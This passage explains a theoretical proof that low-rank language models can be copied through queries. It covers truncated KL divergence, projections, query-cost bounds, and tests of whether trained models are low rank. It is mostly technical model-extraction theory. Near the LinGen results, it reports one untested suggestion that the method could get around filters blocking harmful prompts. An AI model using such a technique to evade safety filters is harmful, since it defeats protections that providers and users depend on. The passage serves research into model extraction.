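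When the copy's combination already satisfies the constraints, the projection does not change it. In the two-state model, if exact rows replaced the reduced vectors, the program would give the same coefficients after baa as the fixed change of basis did in part one, 0.863 and 0.137. The two methods differ once errors have pushed w outside the set of allowed rows.

The copy can't compute these projections in advance, because each one depends on the coefficients of the text so far, and there are exponentially many possible texts.

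### Negative probabilities and truncated KL

A combination with negative coefficients can produce negative probabilities. Part one gave four rows with r4 = r2 + r3 − r1, where r4 is (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5). If the copy's coefficients are 1, 1.01 and −1.01 instead, the combination is

r2 + 1.01 · r3 − 1.01 · r1 = (−0.005, 0.505, 0, 0.5)

The entries still add up to 1, but the first is negative. KL divergence involves the logarithm of every entry, and a negative number has no real logarithm. Even a zero entry can make the divergence infinite.

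Liu and Moitra therefore set a small positive floor u_i for each entry and define

KL_{≥u}(x‖y) = Σ_i x_i · log( max(x_i, u_i) / max(y_i, u_i) )

Inside the logarithm, any entry below its floor is replaced by the floor. Suppose a continuation has true probability 0.01 and the copy's combination gives it −0.005. With a floor of 10^−8, this continuation contributes 0.01 × log(10^6), or about 0.14, to the divergence, which is large for such a rare continuation but finite.

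The floors slightly distort the divergence. Raising entries to their floors can make them add up to more than 1, so the truncated divergence can be negative. With a floor of 0.001 for each entry, the combination above becomes (0.001, 0.505, 0.001, 0.5), which adds up to 1.007, and its truncated divergence from r4 is about −0.005. So the projection fact needs a correction:

KL_{≥u}(z‖z\*) ≤ KL_{≥u}(z‖w) + log(‖w‖₁ + ‖u‖₁)

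If w has few negative entries and the floors are tiny, the sum in the last term is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to 0.

In the algorithm, the floors depend on the constant c. Let η₀ be the accuracy that the proof works with internally, which is smaller than the final accuracy η. Liu and Moitra set

c = η₀^(10·O·S·T)

The paper's pseudocode has a minus sign in the exponent, which would make c enormous, but the proof uses the value given here. With two tokens in the alphabet, rank 2, strings of 100 tokens and η₀ = 0.01, c is 10^−8,000. Step 2's threshold, 2c^0.1, is then 2 × 10^−800, so in effect the step changes only values that are zero or negative. The step is still necessary because the copy draws a token from these probabilities and then divides by that token's probability. The threshold keeps every p_o above c^0.1, so the division can't make the reweighted coefficients arbitrarily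 large.

Such extreme values don't ruin the error bounds, because they enter the divergence through logarithms, and log(1/c) is only 10 · O · S · T · log(1/η₀), or about 18,400 in the example. For the same reason, the reduced vectors preserve the divergence even when the coefficients on its second side are astronomically large, provided those on the first side are at most a small multiple of S. The reweighted combination w is on the second side, so its large coefficients do little harm.

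### A minimum probability for every token

Floors on the copy's probabilities are safe only if they lie below the true probabilities. Otherwise, truncation would change the true row as well as the copy's estimate. The stand-in distribution must therefore give every token some minimum probability after every prefix, even if the target assigns that token zero probability there.

The copier arranges this while it records its estimates in the tree. It raises any next-token probability below ε/(100 · O²) to at least that value, where ε is the accuracy of the next-token estimates, and adjusts the others so that all the probabilities still add up to 1. For an alphabet of 50,000 tokens and ε = 0.0001, the minimum is 4 × 10^−16. Even if the copier raised the probability of almost every token, the total change would be about 2 × 10^−11, far less than the error it already allows.

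This minimum is much larger than c. The stand-in therefore gives every continuation of n tokens a probability of at least c^n, which is above the floor of c^(n+1) for that length. So truncation never changes a true row, and the truncated divergence of the copy's combination from that row is an ordinary KL divergence, apart from the small excess in the total.

### Positively representable prefixes

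The projection fact applies only to members of the allowed set, so the true row has to be in that set, at least approximately. The spanner doesn't guarantee this, because its combination for a prefix may be slightly negative at some continuations, which would violate the second constraint.

Liu and Moitra call a prefix positively representable if it has a representation without this defect. The coefficients must be at most 2S in absolute value, and the combined row must be close to the true one and give every sampled continuation a probability above a small positive bound. The definition places no condition on continuations outside the sample, because the sampling program never uses them.

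To show that most prefixes qualify, the proof raises every coefficient of the spanner's representation by a small amount. In the example with r4, adding 0.02 to each of the three coefficients changes the combination from

(−0.005, 0.505, 0, 0.5) to (0.015, 0.515, 0.02, 0.51)

Removing the negative entry changed the vector by 0.06 in L1 distance. Dividing by the new total, 1.06, makes the entries add up to 1 again. This may push some coefficients a little past 2S, which is why the program allows 3S. These steps only show that the allowed set contains a suitable point, and the copy doesn't perform them.

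In general, adding √γ to each coefficient, where γ is the accuracy of the spanner, raises the combination's value at each continuation by √γ times that continuation's total probability under the spanning prefixes. A continuation can stay below the bound only if the original combination was quite negative there compared with that total. The true row is never negative and the combination is within 2Sγ of it, so the negative entries sum to at most 2Sγ in absolute value. The continuations that stay below the bound therefore have a total probability of only about 2S√γ under the spanning prefixes, and the sample is unlikely to contain one.

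Because c is tiny, continuations with probability √c are also very unlikely to enter the sample. Even if all 10^30 continuations of 100 binary tokens had probability √c, or 10^−4,000, their total probability would be only 10^−3,970.

Some prefixes still fail the test, and after one of these the projection may return a poor row. At each length, the stand-in generates such a prefix with probability at most η₀, so a random string passes through one with probability at most about T · η₀. Because of the floors, the truncated divergence is at most about 2T · log(1/c), so these rare strings add very little to the average. With ordinary KL divergence, a single such prefix could make the average infinite.

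### From one token to the whole string

Let D_t be the average truncated divergence between the true row of a prefix of length t and the copy's combination for that prefix. The average is over prefixes the stand-in would generate, excluding those that fail the test above. D_0 is zero because a coefficient of 1 on the empty string represents the empty prefix's row exactly.

Reweighting by the next token doesn't increase the average. KL divergence satisfies a chain rule, which splits the divergence between two distributions over continuations into a part for the next token and a part for everything after it:

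KL(P‖Q) = KL(P₁‖Q₁) + Σ_o P₁(o) · KL(P(· | o)‖Q(· | o))

P₁ and Q₁ are the next-token distributions. The first term is never negative, so the average divergence after the token is at most the divergence before it.

Suppose the four entries of z and w in the earlier example are the probabilities of aa, ab, ba and bb. Both rows give a and b probability ½ each as the next token. If it is a, the rows for the following token are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5), and the divergence rises from 0.041 to 0.082. If it is b, the two rows agree and the divergence drops to zero. The average over the two cases is still 0.041.

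The projection doesn't increase the divergence either, except for small losses. Liu and Moitra bound these by three terms of size √η₀ each. One is for errors in the reduced vectors and the gap between the true row and the nearest allowed one, another is for rows that don't add up to exactly 1, and the last is for prefixes that aren't positively representable. So

D_{t+1} ≤ D_t + 3√η₀

and after T tokens the divergence is at most 3T√η₀. With η₀ = 10^−10, each token adds 0.00003, and 100 tokens add 0.003. If the accumulated error also doubled at each token, it would pass 1 within 16 tokens.

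The theorem is about total variation distance, so Liu and Moitra apply Pinsker's inequality, but only after bounding the accumulated KL divergence. By this inequality, the total variation distance between two distributions is at most √(KL/2). A projection may increase the L1 distance at some tokens, but this doesn't matter as long as the KL divergence stays small.

For small enough η₀, the average divergence at every length is at most η₀^0.4. Few prefixes can have a divergence far above the average, so by Pinsker's inequality, all but a fraction 2η₀^0.2 of prefixes have a row within L1 distance η₀^0.1 of the true one. After these typical prefixes, the copy's next-token probabilities are within total variation distance 2η₀^0.1 of the stand-in's.

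To extend this to whole strings, Liu and Moitra introduce a hybrid that writes like the copy until it reaches an atypical prefix and like the stand-in from then on. The hybrid is close to the copy because atypical prefixes are rare, and it is close to the stand-in because their next-token probabilities nearly agree everywhere. Adding the two distances shows that the copy's distribution over whole strings is within

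10 · T · η₀^0.1

of the stand-in's in total variation distance. This bound is loose. With η₀ = 10^−10 and T = 100, it equals 100 and gives no information, because total variation distance never exceeds 1. To reach the accuracy η that the theorem promises, the proof sets η₀ = (0.1 · η/T)^10, which makes the bound exactly η. The stand-in is much closer than this to the target, so the copy is close to the target too.

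### Extra computation at generation time

Liu and Moitra describe the projection step as an example in which, at least in theory, letting a model solve harder problems while it generates text can greatly improve its performance. They compare this with the philosophy behind OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers, and add that there is little theory of when such extra computation provably helps. They kept the remark in the abstract of the published version. In his slides, Moitra makes the narrower claim that solving a projection problem, instead of just cutting off the coefficients, makes generation more robust for longer strings.

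The proof establishes half of this claim, that a polynomial-size description is enough to generate accurate text of any length T when there is a projection after every token. It doesn't show that the extra computation is necessary. For the fixed change of basis, Liu and Moitra have only an upper bound that grows exponentially, which doesn't prove that the method fails. They also don't rule out that a program that does less computation could achieve good accuracy from the same description, and they don't test either method on a real model. The comparison with o1 is loose too, since the copy uses its extra computation to correct numerical errors and can at best match its target.

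*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that Moitra co-wrote, gives stronger evidence in a different setting. It studies a language model that works with a verifier, a program that estimates how promising an unfinished text is. The simple method chooses each token with probability proportional to the model's probability times the verifier's estimate. In one example, the model writes *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and the aim is to sample uniformly from the strings without *c*. The verifier is correct except that it overrates any text ending in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε. The simple method then writes *a* too often, and for strings of T tokens, its total variation distance from the correct distribution grows in proportion to ε√T until it levels off. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 tokens, the distance is about 0.55.

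Rohatgi and colleagues' alternative sometimes deletes the last token and tries again. If the verifier's estimates are correct to within a constant factor and the program can score finished texts exactly, this method can get as close as desired to the correct distribution, however long the text is. The number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the length. In this example, they prove that the simple method fails and that extra computation fixes the failure with the same verifier, although other methods that take little computation might also work.

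They also find that errors don't build up when the verifier's estimates are consistent, meaning exactly right for some slightly different goal. The copier's stand-in is consistent in a similar way, but the copy loses this consistency when it replaces the stand-in with a few spanning prefixes at each length.

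## Query and time costs read from the proof

A small target model with rank S = 10, an alphabet of O = 50 tokens and strings of T = 20 tokens has about 10^34 possible strings. Liu and Moitra's algorithm stores at most 200 spanning prefixes, ten for each length, and at most 10,000 one-token extensions of them. If the probabilities were known exactly, the idealised copy from part one would need only O · T · S² = 100,000 numbers to describe the model completely. According to the theorem, a copier who has only samples can also succeed with polynomially many queries and in polynomial time, but it doesn't give explicit polynomials.

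### What "polynomial" promises

Doubling the length T multiplies a polynomial bound by a constant, but that constant can be large. One part of this proof gives a factor of T^28, which becomes about 270 million times larger when T doubles.

The guarantee is also useful only when the rank S is small. Every model has some rank, so the theorem covers every model. For strings of 20 tokens from an alphabet of 50, the rank can be as high as 50^10, about 10^17, because the table for ten-token prefixes has that many rows and columns. For models near this limit, a bound polynomial in S is exponential in the string length T. In his slides, Moitra therefore calls a model low rank only if its rank is itself bounded by a polynomial.

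### From the accuracy of the copy to the cost of one estimate

The theorem gives no exponents, but several steps of its proof do. Working backwards from the accuracy of the finished copy shows how the costs build up. Suppose the copier wants a copy within η = 0.1 of the small model.

The proof works with the much smaller internal accuracy from part three:

η₀ = (0.1 · η/T)^10

For the small model this is about 10^−33. For strings of 100 tokens it is 10^−40, and estimating a single probability that accurately by counting would take around 10^80 samples, more than any copier could draw. The remaining steps make the bound much larger.

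The stored reduced vectors have to preserve distances and divergences to within η₀. The norm-preservation lemma guarantees this if the copier samples at least

k = 100 · m · r⁴ · log⁴(m/(τ · δ · η₀)) / η₀²

continuations from each prefix. Here m is the number of prefixes, r limits both the size of the coefficients and how many of them are non-zero, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and τ is the smallest truncation threshold. The proof uses r = 10S, and there are at most S · (O + 1) = 510 prefixes of each length to store vectors for. The formula then gives about 3 × 10^111 continuations per prefix. If we multiply out all the factors and ignore the remaining logarithms, k grows in proportion to

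S⁹ · O⁵ · T²⁸ / η²⁰

The spanner error γ depends on k. With more sampled continuations, there is a greater chance that one of them falls where the spanner's combination of rows is negative, so γ must be at most one over some polynomial in k. Liu and Moitra don't specify that polynomial. Even if γ could be as large as 1/k, the lemma on distributional spanners would call for

(S/γ)^10 · log(1/δ)

random prefixes of each length, which is more than 10^1,120.

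Finally, the error ε in each next-token estimate must be small enough for the robust spanner algorithm to work on vectors of this number and length. The proof bounds the noise in the reduced vectors by ε^0.1, so ε must be below the tenth power of the noise that the algorithm tolerates. Estimating a probability to within ε by counting samples takes roughly 1/ε² queries.

For the small model, the chain looks like this:

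| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the finished copy, η | 0.1 |
| Internal accuracy, η₀ | about 10^−33 |
| Continuations per stored prefix, k | about 3 × 10^111 |
| Spanner error, γ | below 10^−111 |
| Random prefixes of each length | more than 10^1,120 |
| Error in each next-token estimate, ε | below 10^−28,000 |
| Queries for each next-token estimate | more than 10^56,000 |

A much cruder method has a better guarantee here. Drawing about 10^36 random strings and recording how often each one appears would give a copy within 0.1 of the target. That is also impractical, but the number is far below the polynomial bound. With this rank, alphabet and accuracy, the polynomial bound becomes the smaller of the two only when the strings are at least tens of thousands of tokens long.

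### Why tiny thresholds don't ruin the bound

The threshold τ in the formula for k is c^T, where c is the constant from part three. For the small model, τ has about 66 million zeros after the decimal point. If the number of samples grew in proportion to 1/τ, the bound would be exponential in T² and the theorem would fail.

The number of samples depends only on the logarithm of 1/τ, which is

log(1/τ) = 10 · O · S · T² · log(1/η₀)

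or about 1.5 × 10^8 for the small model. Because the floors limit the logarithms in the truncated divergence, no sampled continuation can contribute more than about 10 · r · m · log(m/τ) to the estimate. The number of samples needed grows with the square of this limit, which accounts for two of the four logarithms in the formula. A third comes from the grid over possible coefficients. The grid has to cover coefficients as large as r/τ, but the number of samples depends only on the logarithm of the number of grid points. The fourth is slack.

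The thresholds still increase the number of continuations through the fourth power of the logarithm. This factor multiplies the number by about 5 × 10^32 in the small model, and it also contributes the T⁸ within T²⁸.

Liu and Moitra analyse the tree of next-token estimates as if the copier had filled in every node, and there are about O^T of them. To make all the estimates accurate at once, they allow each node a failure probability of only δ/O^T, another exponentially small number. The probability of a bad estimate falls exponentially with the number of samples, so this requirement multiplies the samples needed by only about T · log O, or 78 for the small model.

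### How loose the bounds are

These figures are upper bounds from this proof. The algorithm might succeed with fewer queries, and so might a different algorithm. Liu and Moitra probably weren't trying to make the figures small, since the exponents are round numbers.

For example, suppose the rank is 10 and the copier wants spanning prefixes that represent 99% of all prefixes, with a 1% chance of failure. The lemma's formula gives a sample of (10/0.01)^10 · log 100, or about 5 × 10^30 random prefixes. But the direct calculation that part two used for rank 2 also works here, and it shows that 8,000 are enough. With a sample of that size, the chance is below 1% that some set of ten has a box that contains the whole sample but leaves out at least 1% of prefixes by probability.

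The exponent in ε^0.1 is also loose. The lemma behind this step gives an exponent close to one half, and using it would reduce the exponents in the last two rows of the table by about three-quarters. The results would still be impractically large, because the losses compound from step to step. A practical analysis would have to treat the steps together, or measure the errors on a real run and stop sampling once they were small enough.

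A simple example gives a lower bound on the number of queries. Suppose the target picks its first token uniformly from ten tokens, draws its second from a different unknown distribution for each of them, and then writes the same fixed token until the end. Its rank is at most 10. Each query gives the copier at most one sample from one of the ten unknown distributions, and learning a distribution over O outcomes to within η takes on the order of O/η² samples. Any copier therefore needs on the order of S · O/η² queries for targets like this one, which is tens of thousands. The number of queries needed to copy the hardest models of this size lies between that and the proof's bound, and the gap is enormous.

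### Learning once, generating many times

The copy has to be learned only once, and can then generate any number of strings without further queries. Generation still takes computing time, and the time stated in the theorem differs from the time the algorithm takes.

The sampling program exceeds the theorem's bound on the time to generate a string, which is polynomial in S, O, T and log(1/η). The program uses stored reduced vectors whose length, according to the proof, is polynomial in 1/η, so reading even one of them in full takes longer than the bound. At every token, the program adds up such vectors and then solves an optimisation problem with a constraint for each entry.

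The formula for k implies that halving η makes the stored vectors about a million times longer, so using them in full takes at least a million times as much work per token. A more efficient program might need only a small part of each vector, but Liu and Moitra don't describe one. The proof ends by restating the running time without justifying it.

This discrepancy is in the full paper of November 2024, which Liu and Moitra had not revised by April 2025. A seven-page conference version followed in June. The main result still holds, because the algorithm as written generates text in time polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η. But the discrepancy invalidates the claim that greater accuracy takes almost no extra work once the copier has finished learning.

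### Later work on the algorithm

The closest follow-up is the December 2025 paper by Golowich and colleagues, including Allen Liu. It changes the assumption about the target and the kind of query but does not improve the 2024 exponents. Its review of earlier research on learning low-rank language models cites only the 2023 and 2024 papers, and mentions no tighter bound, lower bound or implementation for the Liu–Moitra algorithm.

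Golowich and colleagues identify a weakness in the 2024 algorithm: it may query prefixes that the target would almost never generate. The algorithm builds its spanning prefixes one token at a time, and it may choose a token much more often than the target would. If it chooses each token with twice the target's probability, it is about a million times more likely than the target to produce the resulting string after 20 tokens, and about 10^30 times more likely after 100.

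This is harmless if the target has low rank on every prefix, as the theorem assumes. It can be a problem if the target is only close to a low-rank model, and only on the kind of text it usually writes. With random samples, such small departures don't matter much. If two distributions are within total variation distance 1/(100n), a learner that draws n samples will see no difference at least 99% of the time. That argument fails when the learner chooses the prefixes, because it may choose those where the two models disagree.

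### Rank as a measure of difficulty

Liu and Moitra suggest that rank measures how hard a model is to steal. Their theorem supports this in one direction, since a model with low rank, a modest alphabet and short strings can be copied in polynomial time. Before 2024, low rank alone was not enough to show that a model was easy to copy, because the algorithm of Kakade and colleagues also needed high fidelity. Rank is also a better guide than the number of hidden states. Noisy parity on long strings needs hundreds of states, but its rank is only 2, and it can be copied using chosen prefixes. The measure depends on the kind of access, though, since random strings are probably not enough to copy even this rank-2 model.

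A high-rank model can still be easy to steal. Suppose a model writes ten random tokens from an alphabet of 50 and then repeats them in order. Like the toy model that repeats its first token, it has the highest possible rank, with about 10^17 independent rows in its table for ten-token prefixes. But a copier who suspects repetition only has to submit a few random prefixes and check whether the model repeats them. The Liu–Moitra algorithm would be useless here because it needs a spanning prefix for every row. Golowich and colleagues note that for recall tasks like this, a description based on logits can be exponentially smaller than one based on probabilities. The rank of 10^17 therefore comes from one way of describing the model and may not affect another method.

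For a provider, this means that a high rank is no evidence of security. At most, it rules out the guarantee for one algorithm.

Exact rank is also too sensitive to be a useful measurement. If a provider shifted every next-token distribution by a random amount of up to 10^−9 in total variation distance, the rank would almost certainly jump to its maximum. Yet a copier who read a million sampled tokens would have at most a 0.1% chance of getting even one answer that the original model wouldn't have given. A sensible measure would have to be the rank of some nearby model. For the Liu–Moitra algorithm, that model has to match the target after every prefix the algorithm might query, including very strange ones, so measuring the rank on ordinary text isn't enough.

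A copier that doesn't know S can run the algorithm with S = 1, 2, 4 and so on, testing each copy. To test a copy, it draws random prefixes from the target and compares the copy's next-token probabilities with estimates of the target's from repeated queries. If the average differences at the T positions add up to less than η, the whole copy is within η of the target and the copier can stop.

This may happen at a value of S well below the exact rank. For example, noisy parity with a noise level very close to ½ would pass the test at S = 1.

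## Tests of the low-rank assumption on trained models

The 2024 theorem applies to a real language model only if that model has low rank or is extremely close to one that does. Modern chatbots do not meet this condition because they can repeat whatever text a user gives them. Trained models have some low-rank structure, but it appears in the logarithms of their probabilities.

### Repeating a string

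Moitra raises the objection in his lecture slides, using ChatGPT as the example. Take N different strings of the same length, and for each string x, form a prefix containing an instruction to repeat x. For x and y among these strings, let B(x, y) be the probability that the model's answer to the request for x begins with y. If the model repeats perfectly, B is the N × N identity matrix, so its rank is N.

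A real model makes mistakes, but B still has rank N if the model repeats each string with probability above one half. The entries in a row add up to at most 1, so the diagonal entry is larger than all the others in its row combined. Suppose there were weights c_y, not all zero, with

Σ_y B(x, y) · c_y = 0 for every x

In the row for the x whose weight c_x is largest in absolute value, the diagonal term is larger than ½|c_x| in absolute value and the other terms add up to less than ½|c_x|, so they can't cancel it. So no such weights exist, and B has rank N. Each column of B is a sum of columns of the prefix-continuation matrix, so that matrix has rank at least N.

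With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of five-token strings is N = 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³. The model doesn't have to repeat all of them correctly, because B can leave out the strings it gets wrong. If it could repeat only one string in a thousand, its rank would still be at least 3 × 10²⁰.

A low-rank model can't come close to this ability. If a model has rank S, then B has at most S non-zero eigenvalues. None of them exceeds 1 in absolute value, because the entries of B are non-negative and each row adds up to at most 1. The sum of the diagonal entries equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so it is at most S. The model therefore repeats a randomly chosen string with probability at most S/N. For a model of rank one million and strings of five tokens, this bound is about 3 × 10^−18.

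### Which models can copy

Moitra's slides cite *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024), which compares how two kinds of neural network copy text. Transformers, the most common design for language models, can access the whole input, while state space models compress it into a memory of fixed size.

Jelassi and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings. To choose the next token, it finds the place in the input where the last n tokens occurred and writes the token that followed them. This fails only if some run of n tokens occurs twice. In a random string of L tokens from an alphabet of size O, the probability of such a repeat is below L²/O^n. With 1,000 tokens, an alphabet of 50,000 and n = 3, this probability is below one in 100 million.

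Jelassi and colleagues also prove that a model whose memory has M possible states copies a random string of L tokens with probability below M/O^L. This is like the bound S/N above, with the number of states in place of the rank. The model's rank can't exceed the number of states, because its continuation depends only on the state of its memory. But the number of states grows exponentially with the size of the memory. They calculate that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each can store at least 2,000 tokens from an alphabet of 50,000. A fixed-size memory therefore doesn't guarantee low rank, and Moitra notes that state space models have the same problem as transformers.

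Jelassi and colleagues tested Pythia transformers with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Mamba state space models of similar sizes. Each prompt contained two copies of a passage from the web and the first word of a third copy, which the model had to complete. On long passages, even the smallest transformer was far more accurate than the largest Mamba model. Both kinds of model did worse when the researchers shuffled the words, and the largest Mamba model copied none of the shuffled 300-token passages correctly. The shuffled test is more relevant here because nearly all of the 3 × 10^23 strings are gibberish.

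### How close to low rank is close enough

Liu and Moitra state their theorem for models of exact rank S, but their proof allows small departures from exact rank. The algorithm works with the stand-in distribution, and most of the analysis needs only that the stand-in is conditionally close to some rank-S model. If the target's next-token distributions are within ε of that model's after every prefix, and the copier's estimates are within ε of the target's, the stand-in is within 2ε of the rank-S model.

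The permitted ε is one over a polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η, and in the earlier cost example it was below 10^−28,000.

Copying rules out low-rank approximation even at much larger errors. Suppose the target repeats every five-token string with probability at least 0.9, and a second model's next-token distributions are always within ε of the target's in total variation distance. The two models' distributions over five-token outputs then differ by at most 5ε, so the second model repeats every string with probability at least 0.9 − 5ε. If ε is below 0.08, this probability is more than one half, so the second model also has rank at least 3 × 10^23. Every model of manageable rank must therefore have a next-token distribution that differs from the target's by at least 0.08 after some prefix.

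A low-rank model could still match the target on typical text if the target rarely produces output that requires copying an arbitrary string. The 2024 proof doesn't cover a match that holds only on typical text, because the algorithm may query very unlikely prefixes.

### Replacing probabilities with logits

A model that writes n random bits and then repeats them has rank 2^n. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) shows that a model with logit rank at most n + 1 can approximate it as closely as desired.

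Their construction keeps the n bits and a constant 1 in memory. To repeat bit j, the model sets the logit of the token 1 to C times that bit and the logit of the token 0 to C/2, so the correct token's logit is always higher by C/2. With C = 20, the model gets about one bit in 22,000 wrong. Every logit is a weighted sum of the n + 1 stored numbers, so the logit rank is at most n + 1.

The same idea works for larger alphabets. Each of 50,000 tokens can have its own code of 16 digits, each +1 or −1. A token's logit can then be proportional to the number of digits in which its code matches that of the token to be repeated, minus the number in which they differ. With these logits, strings of five tokens need a logit rank of only about 80, but a rank of 3 × 10^23. Low logit rank therefore doesn't imply low rank, and measurements of logits can't support the assumption of the 2024 theorem.

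The table of logits has one row for each prefix h and one column for each pair of a continuation f and a next token z. Its entry is

log Pr[z | hf] − (the average of log Pr[z′ | hf] over all tokens z′)

Unlike the prefix-continuation matrix, it records the prediction for one token after the continuation, and the continuation can have any length.

In a typical language model, the columns with an empty continuation have limited rank. The model computes its next-token logits by multiplying a list of internal numbers by a fixed matrix, so their rank can't exceed the length of that list. This bound doesn't extend to longer continuations. Even if all the next-token logits were multiples of a single vector, the multiple could depend arbitrarily on the full text hf, and the whole table could have a very large rank.

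### Measuring the tables

Moitra's slides include an early measurement of log probabilities for a model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The measurement used 10,000 prefixes and 10,000 continuations of 32 tokens each. Moitra concludes only that a low-rank approximation "sometimes" works.

Golowich and colleagues tested five trained models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters: OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b, Gemma-1b and Mamba-1.4b. They used Wikipedia text for the results in the main tables, and also tested OLMo-1b on scientific papers, computer code, mathematics and web pages.

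Each main table combined about 10,000 prefixes of 50 to 200 characters with about 10,000 continuations of up to 150 characters. The prefixes and continuations came from different passages, so joining them usually produced a text that changed subject partway through. Including every token would have produced about 10^13 entries, so the tables included only the 50 tokens to which the model assigned the highest probability after each continuation on its own. Tests with 200 tokens, or with 50 random ones, gave similar results.

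The best rank-r approximation of such a table keeps the r largest singular values and discards the rest, and its squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded values. In the trained models, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^−α, with α slightly above ½ for most tables and about 0.536 for OLMo-7b.

The value ½ is a threshold. Above it, the sum of the squares stays bounded as the table grows, so a fixed rank achieves a given relative error on tables of any size. Below it, a small error requires a rank proportional to the size of the table, which would be infeasible for the full table because its size is exponential in the length of the text.

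An α just above ½ is only a weak advantage, though, because the relative error shrinks as r^(½ − α), which is r^−0.036 for OLMo-7b. If the power law continued indefinitely, halving the error would require a rank about 230 million times larger. Golowich and colleagues also report that the fitted α tends to fall slightly as the tables grow, and a small further drop would bring it to ½.

They also converted the approximate logits back into next-token probabilities and measured the average KL divergence from the true ones over the 50 tokens they had kept. For OLMo-7b, this error fell roughly as a power of the rank between ranks 5 and 500. At each rank, tables with up to 16 times fewer entries gave similar errors. The baseline was a rank-1 table that predicts the next token from the continuation without using the prefix. This comparison matters because a continuation of 100 characters often determines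 the next word by itself.

The low-rank structure comes from training. Before training, OLMo-1b had an α of about 0.374, well below the threshold. The error of its low-rank approximations dropped sharply early in training and then rose slowly. Golowich and colleagues don't know why.

### Generating text from unrelated prompts

If one row of the table is nearly a weighted sum of others, the same weights might predict how the model would continue that row's prefix. Golowich and colleagues tested this on OLMo-1b with a procedure they call LinGen. For each target prompt, a snippet of Wikipedia text, it works as follows:

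1. Take 40,000 other Wikipedia snippets as prefixes and 10,000 more as continuations.
2. Find the weights that best express the target prompt's row as a combination of the 40,000 other rows.
3. To write a token, attach the text generated so far to each of the 40,000 prefixes and get the model's next-token logits.
4. Add up these logits with the weights from step 2, turn the result into probabilities and draw a token. Then repeat from step 3.

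In a harder version, they shuffled all the tokens among the prefixes and did the same with the continuations used to find the weights. The model was then given only nonsense followed by the new text.

They generated five continuations of 15 tokens for each of 50 target prompts. The version of the paper published at the ICLR conference in 2026 gives the KL divergence between each method's next-token probabilities and those of the full model, added up over the 15 tokens:

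| Method | Ordinary prefixes | Nonsense prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| LinGen | 2.85 | 4.95 |
| LinGen with weights fitted only to the first next token | 10.79 | 14.41 |
| OLMo-1b limited to the last five tokens | 17.77 | 17.56 |
| OLMo-1b at the end of its first training stage | 6.46 | 6.55 |

LinGen was closer to the finished model than an earlier version of that model was. The longer continuations matter. In the second row, weights fitted only to the first token of each continuation predicted that token well, but the generated text soon diverged from the finished model's.

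One prompt introduced a radio station in Stuart, Oklahoma, and ended with "The station is". With nonsense prefixes, one continuation was "locally owned by Quad Cities Radio", though another began with the garbled "a 24/7 transmitter reports that broadcasts to Tulsa". Both continuations stayed on topic, although the model was not given the prompt during generation.

Finding the weights in step 2, however, had already required querying the model on the target prompt followed by each of the 10,000 continuations. Golowich and colleagues expect that a different, perhaps weaker, model could supply the weights, since they found that different models' tables share many of the same linear relationships. They also suggest that LinGen could get around filters that block harmful prompts, but they tested neither idea.

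LinGen isn't an efficient copy, because every new token takes 40,000 queries to the original model. These results also don't establish the kind of closeness that the 2024 theorem guarantees. For a total KL divergence of 2.85, Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of √(2.85/2), or about 1.19, on the total variation distance, which is uninformative because that distance never exceeds 1. The experiment also doesn't show that a few hundred prefixes would be enough, since the weights covered all 40,000 prefixes.

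### A slower decline in OLMo2-1b

In their December 2025 paper, which proves a learning theorem for models of approximately low logit rank, Golowich and colleagues instead measured the error as the average absolute difference between the true logits and their low-rank approximations. They sampled 4,000 prefixes and 4,000 continuations of 1 to 20 tokens from OLMo2-1b itself, except that they chose the last token of each prefix uniformly at random.

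Between ranks 5 and 500, this error fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1, so a hundredfold increase in rank removed only about 37% of it. At this rate, halving the error requires a rank about 1,000 times larger, and reducing it to a tenth requires a rank 10 billion times larger.

The error was nearly the same for tables with half or a quarter as many entries. From this, Golowich and colleagues infer that the error would also stay low over the full table, with each prefix and continuation weighted by how often the model writes it. They also point out that, under the power law, the rank needed for an error of ε is polynomial in 1/ε. However, the polynomial has degree 10. Their theorem requires the error to fall as a large power of the rank, and the measured decline is much too slow to meet that condition.

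### From a sample to the full table

Sampling rows and columns from a table can't raise its rank. A sampled table can therefore prove that the full table has high rank, but not that it has low rank. A table with 4,000 rows has rank at most 4,000, whatever the model. The case for low logit rank depends on how the approximation error changes with the size of the table. Larger tables did not have clearly larger errors at the same rank, as they should have if the approximations worked only because the tables were small. This is good evidence of approximately low rank for typical prefixes and continuations at the sizes tested.

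A sample can miss a large amount of structure. Suppose a researcher sampled 10,000 requests to repeat a five-token string and, independently, 10,000 five-token answers, then recorded the probability of each answer given each request. The chance that any answer matched any request would be about 3 × 10^−16. The table would contain almost only tiny numbers, so a matrix of zeros would approximate it well, even though the full block of all such requests and answers has rank 3 × 10^23. Any larger sample of feasible size would look the same.

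Logit tables are less exposed to this problem because each entry concerns a single token. But both sets of measurements paired prefixes with independently chosen continuations, whereas in real text the continuation depends on the prefix. LinGen is a better test in this respect because each new token followed from the target prompt, but it covered only 50 prompts and one small model.

Averages can also hide rare failures. If a certain kind of prompt makes up one in a million prefixes, a sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of including it. The largest model measured had about 7 billion parameters, and the prefixes were no longer than a few sentences, so the measurements don't show whether the same pattern holds for a frontier model given a long conversation or a whole document.

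## A second proof: learning from logits in place of samples

In December 2025, Golowich and colleagues proved that a copier who can look up logits can efficiently copy any language model whose logit tables are close enough to low rank on average. Allen Liu worked on both this proof and the 2024 one. In both, the copy writes text by updating a combination of stored prefixes after every token. But the 2024 methods for shortening the rows and controlling the coefficients fail when the copy combines logits, so the new algorithm replaces them.

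### Closeness on average

For a prefix h, a continuation f and a token z, let the logit table's entry L(h, fz) be the centred logit of z after the text hf. A model has logit rank d if no such table has rank above d.

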